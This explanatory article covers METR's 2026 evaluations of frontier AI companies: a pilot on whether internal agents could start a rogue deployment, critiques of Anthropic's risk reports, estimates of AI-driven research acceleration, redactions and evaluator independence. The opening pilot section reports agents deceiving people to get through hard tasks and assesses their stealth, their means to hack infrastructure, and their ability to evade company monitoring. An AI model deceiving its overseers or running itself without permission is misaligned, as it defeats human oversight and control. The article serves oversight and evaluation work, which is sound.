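The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Each also described how its staff used and monitored agents and how fast its models were improving.

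METR grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it combined benchmark results with eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves than at work that is easy to check.

On motive, agents had often deceived people to get through hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR judged that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Its later work with OpenAI also found weaknesses.

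METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months as models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

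The terms were better than those of 2025, when OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This time no company could block the public report, although each decided which of its own confidential information METR could include. But any company could leave the pilot silently before approving that information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the draft findings.

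METR acknowledged a less formal pressure: its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the industry's general condition than about which of the four companies was the most careless.

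### Checking a company's own argument

METR also reviews risk assessments that companies write about themselves. These reviews require less access, and they can expose weak reasoning even when the conclusion is right.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

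METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. After the review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report.

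METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, released in August. The public version put the effect of AI on Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

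The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was.

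### The assessment of Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study examined AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI systems speed up the development of new AI systems.

A small METR team worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on each main stage of training and the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. The team also had staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the team got more than it had expected. The team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied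 on Anthropic's scores for them.

To estimate the pace of progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR placed each model on a timeline and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR could use the day most of Anthropic's employees got access to it. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

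The answer depends on how the index converts benchmark results into points. Suppose models gained 10 points in the year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after. The ratio is 1.9 only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. If the newest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, those 19 points might be worth only 11 of the earlier ones, and the ratio falls to 1.1. METR tried several assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most fitted the data about equally well.

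| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team, on all the evidence | About 2 times (roughly 1.3 to 3) |

The last row is a judgement by most of METR's team, not a statistical result. They thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They based this partly on evidence they couldn't publish. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

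Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so part of the increase may simply have been catching up with its competitors. This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. But a company that was only catching up should slow down once it reaches the front, and the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump.

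### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one employee said it was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on an answer.

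In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they tried many more ideas once AI did the programming. AI still mainly assisted with research that people directed, although employees described early signs of more independent work in parts of model training.

In informal Slack polls, employees voting by emoji estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if employees do work 12 times as fast, models could be improving only twice as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may then wait days for it to run.

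Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to see how large the gain for each researcher would have to be. A model's overall capability, measured as effective compute, depends on training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, which means their progress has to triple.

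Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute for experiments, tripling the progress takes 3², or nine, times as much research labour. Cotra allowed for uncertainty in how much algorithms had sped up and got a range of about four to nine. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate of the present gain to about ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

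Ten is close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but both numbers are uncertain. If METR's low figure of 1.3 is right, the same calculation gives 1.6², or about 2.6, before any allowance for harder ideas. If researchers' work matters more than experiments, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 in place of the square root, tripling progress takes a gain of about 4.8 instead of nine. The poll figure is uncertain because developers can badly misjudge their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial had shown.

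The calculation is more useful as a warning that AI has to do much more than double each researcher's work to double the pace of progress without extra computing power. If AI did double the pace that way at Anthropic, the company's agents were already doing, or speeding up, most of the work that goes into a new model.

A bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, could stop the pace from rising further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

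### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

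Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how it doubled its pace would be valuable to every competitor, and if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would add to the danger. But the same reason would also justify removing almost any evidence of how dangerous the situation was.

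Full publication would have let other experts try to interpret and combine the evidence, though it might not have ended the argument. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Without that evidence, readers have to choose between trusting METR's judgement and relying on an index whose results range from 1.1 to 2.9.

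### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

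In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's study a few days later and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She took no part in her colleagues' study and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

Her reading is reasonable, but METR's result doesn't quite establish it. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic was slow for part of that period, its fastest earlier rate was higher than METR's baseline, and the true factor is below two. METR also measured well-specified tasks, but the policy refers to overall capabilities. Models may well be improving more slowly at open-ended work, which benchmarks hardly cover.

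The 80% estimate raises another difficulty, because if progress went from one unit a year to two and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought the pace to only 1.8. Whether this counts depends on how strictly Anthropic reads "plausibly attributable". In Cotra's favour, the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes. A company that measures its pace at about two and sees nothing to stop it rising has good reason to expect more than two.

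Anthropic's "may imminently meet" and Cotra's "already crossed" therefore differ less than they seem to, because the data can't distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. A threshold designed as a warning has little value if a company waits for certainty. METR's result supports treating the threshold as crossed, even though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has met every condition.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

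The two companies may be in different positions, which would also fit METR's lower estimate when it included other companies' models. But the comparison isn't fair, because Google DeepMind reported on itself using its own index, and METR has published no comparable investigation of it. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). An outside team with access to Google's records could find out how his statement fits with October's steady index.

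### How independent the evaluators are

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The company could have ended the arrangement, and METR would have lost its only source for this kind of evidence.

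Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for some of the model use that companies now give it for free.

Donors cannot replace the access that companies provide. The field is also small, and evaluators have close staff ties to the companies. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and an Anthropic employee initiated the project in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic earlier in the year. These ties help evaluators know what to ask for, but they may also make it harder to publish findings that would embarrass former colleagues or end a useful collaboration. METR described this pressure after its pilot.

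METR's record gives some evidence that it resists the pressure. It told Anthropic that a survey didn't support its conclusion, pointed out the miscounted answer, and published both criticisms. The November finding is weaker evidence because, although it corrected the impression Anthropic had given in August, it also fitted Amodei's public argument that AI was speeding up dangerously and that the whole industry should slow down.

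The formal terms have improved unevenly. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August risk report under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November study, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Under an approach it set out in October, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

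That right is very valuable because a company can no longer remove awkward evidence and leave a document that looks complete. However, it doesn't let anyone check the conclusion. A reader who learns that the most informative evidence is missing knows how much less to rely on the published part, but has to trust METR about whether the missing part supports the conclusion.

Deeper access also makes evaluators a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A company that has shared details of its training can reasonably ask how well METR protects them, and may also use this concern as a reason to share less.

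The alternatives are limited for now. Researchers can study public data, as Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did for METR when they looked for an acceleration in published discoveries, but public data leave out whatever a company keeps to itself. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but legislators would still need experts to interpret the evidence, and many of the people qualified to do that already work for AI companies or for evaluators such as METR.

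### The rules and promises that rely on evaluators

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but there are no agreed rules for showing that an AI system won't try to escape human control. Governments and companies have nevertheless begun to rely on outside evaluators.

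In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission published an accompanying code of practice in 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The promise covers tests of models and doesn't give anyone a right to months of interviews and access to internal records, as METR had at Anthropic.

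METR's staff have written a guide to the code and to several US state laws. One of these, California's SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to involve any.

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes the relevant one as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone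 has settled what the auditors should check.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed much stronger legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of this is law, but Anthropic has adopted a small part of it as an experiment and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

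If evaluators had a legal right to work inside the companies, the companies couldn't influence them by threatening to withdraw access. The waiting period would also make the evaluators' job harder, because they would have to decide quickly whether a new model was "much stronger" than the last one, and the decision would have to hold up if a company with billions of dollars at stake challenged it.

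Regulators could avoid that judgement by measuring the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to do. In a December 2026 Anthropic post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave reasons to doubt that this would work. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, so a limit at the same level would miss most of those Claude models.

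Kaplan's post isn't binding, but it strengthens the case for tying a slowdown to AI's measured abilities. The Anthropic assessment shows how hard that would be to enforce. If a law made companies pause whenever AI doubled the pace of progress, the same benchmark scores could put Anthropic below the threshold, at 1.1 times the usual pace, or above it, at 2.9 times. The result depends on an assumption about task difficulty that the data can't confirm or rule out.
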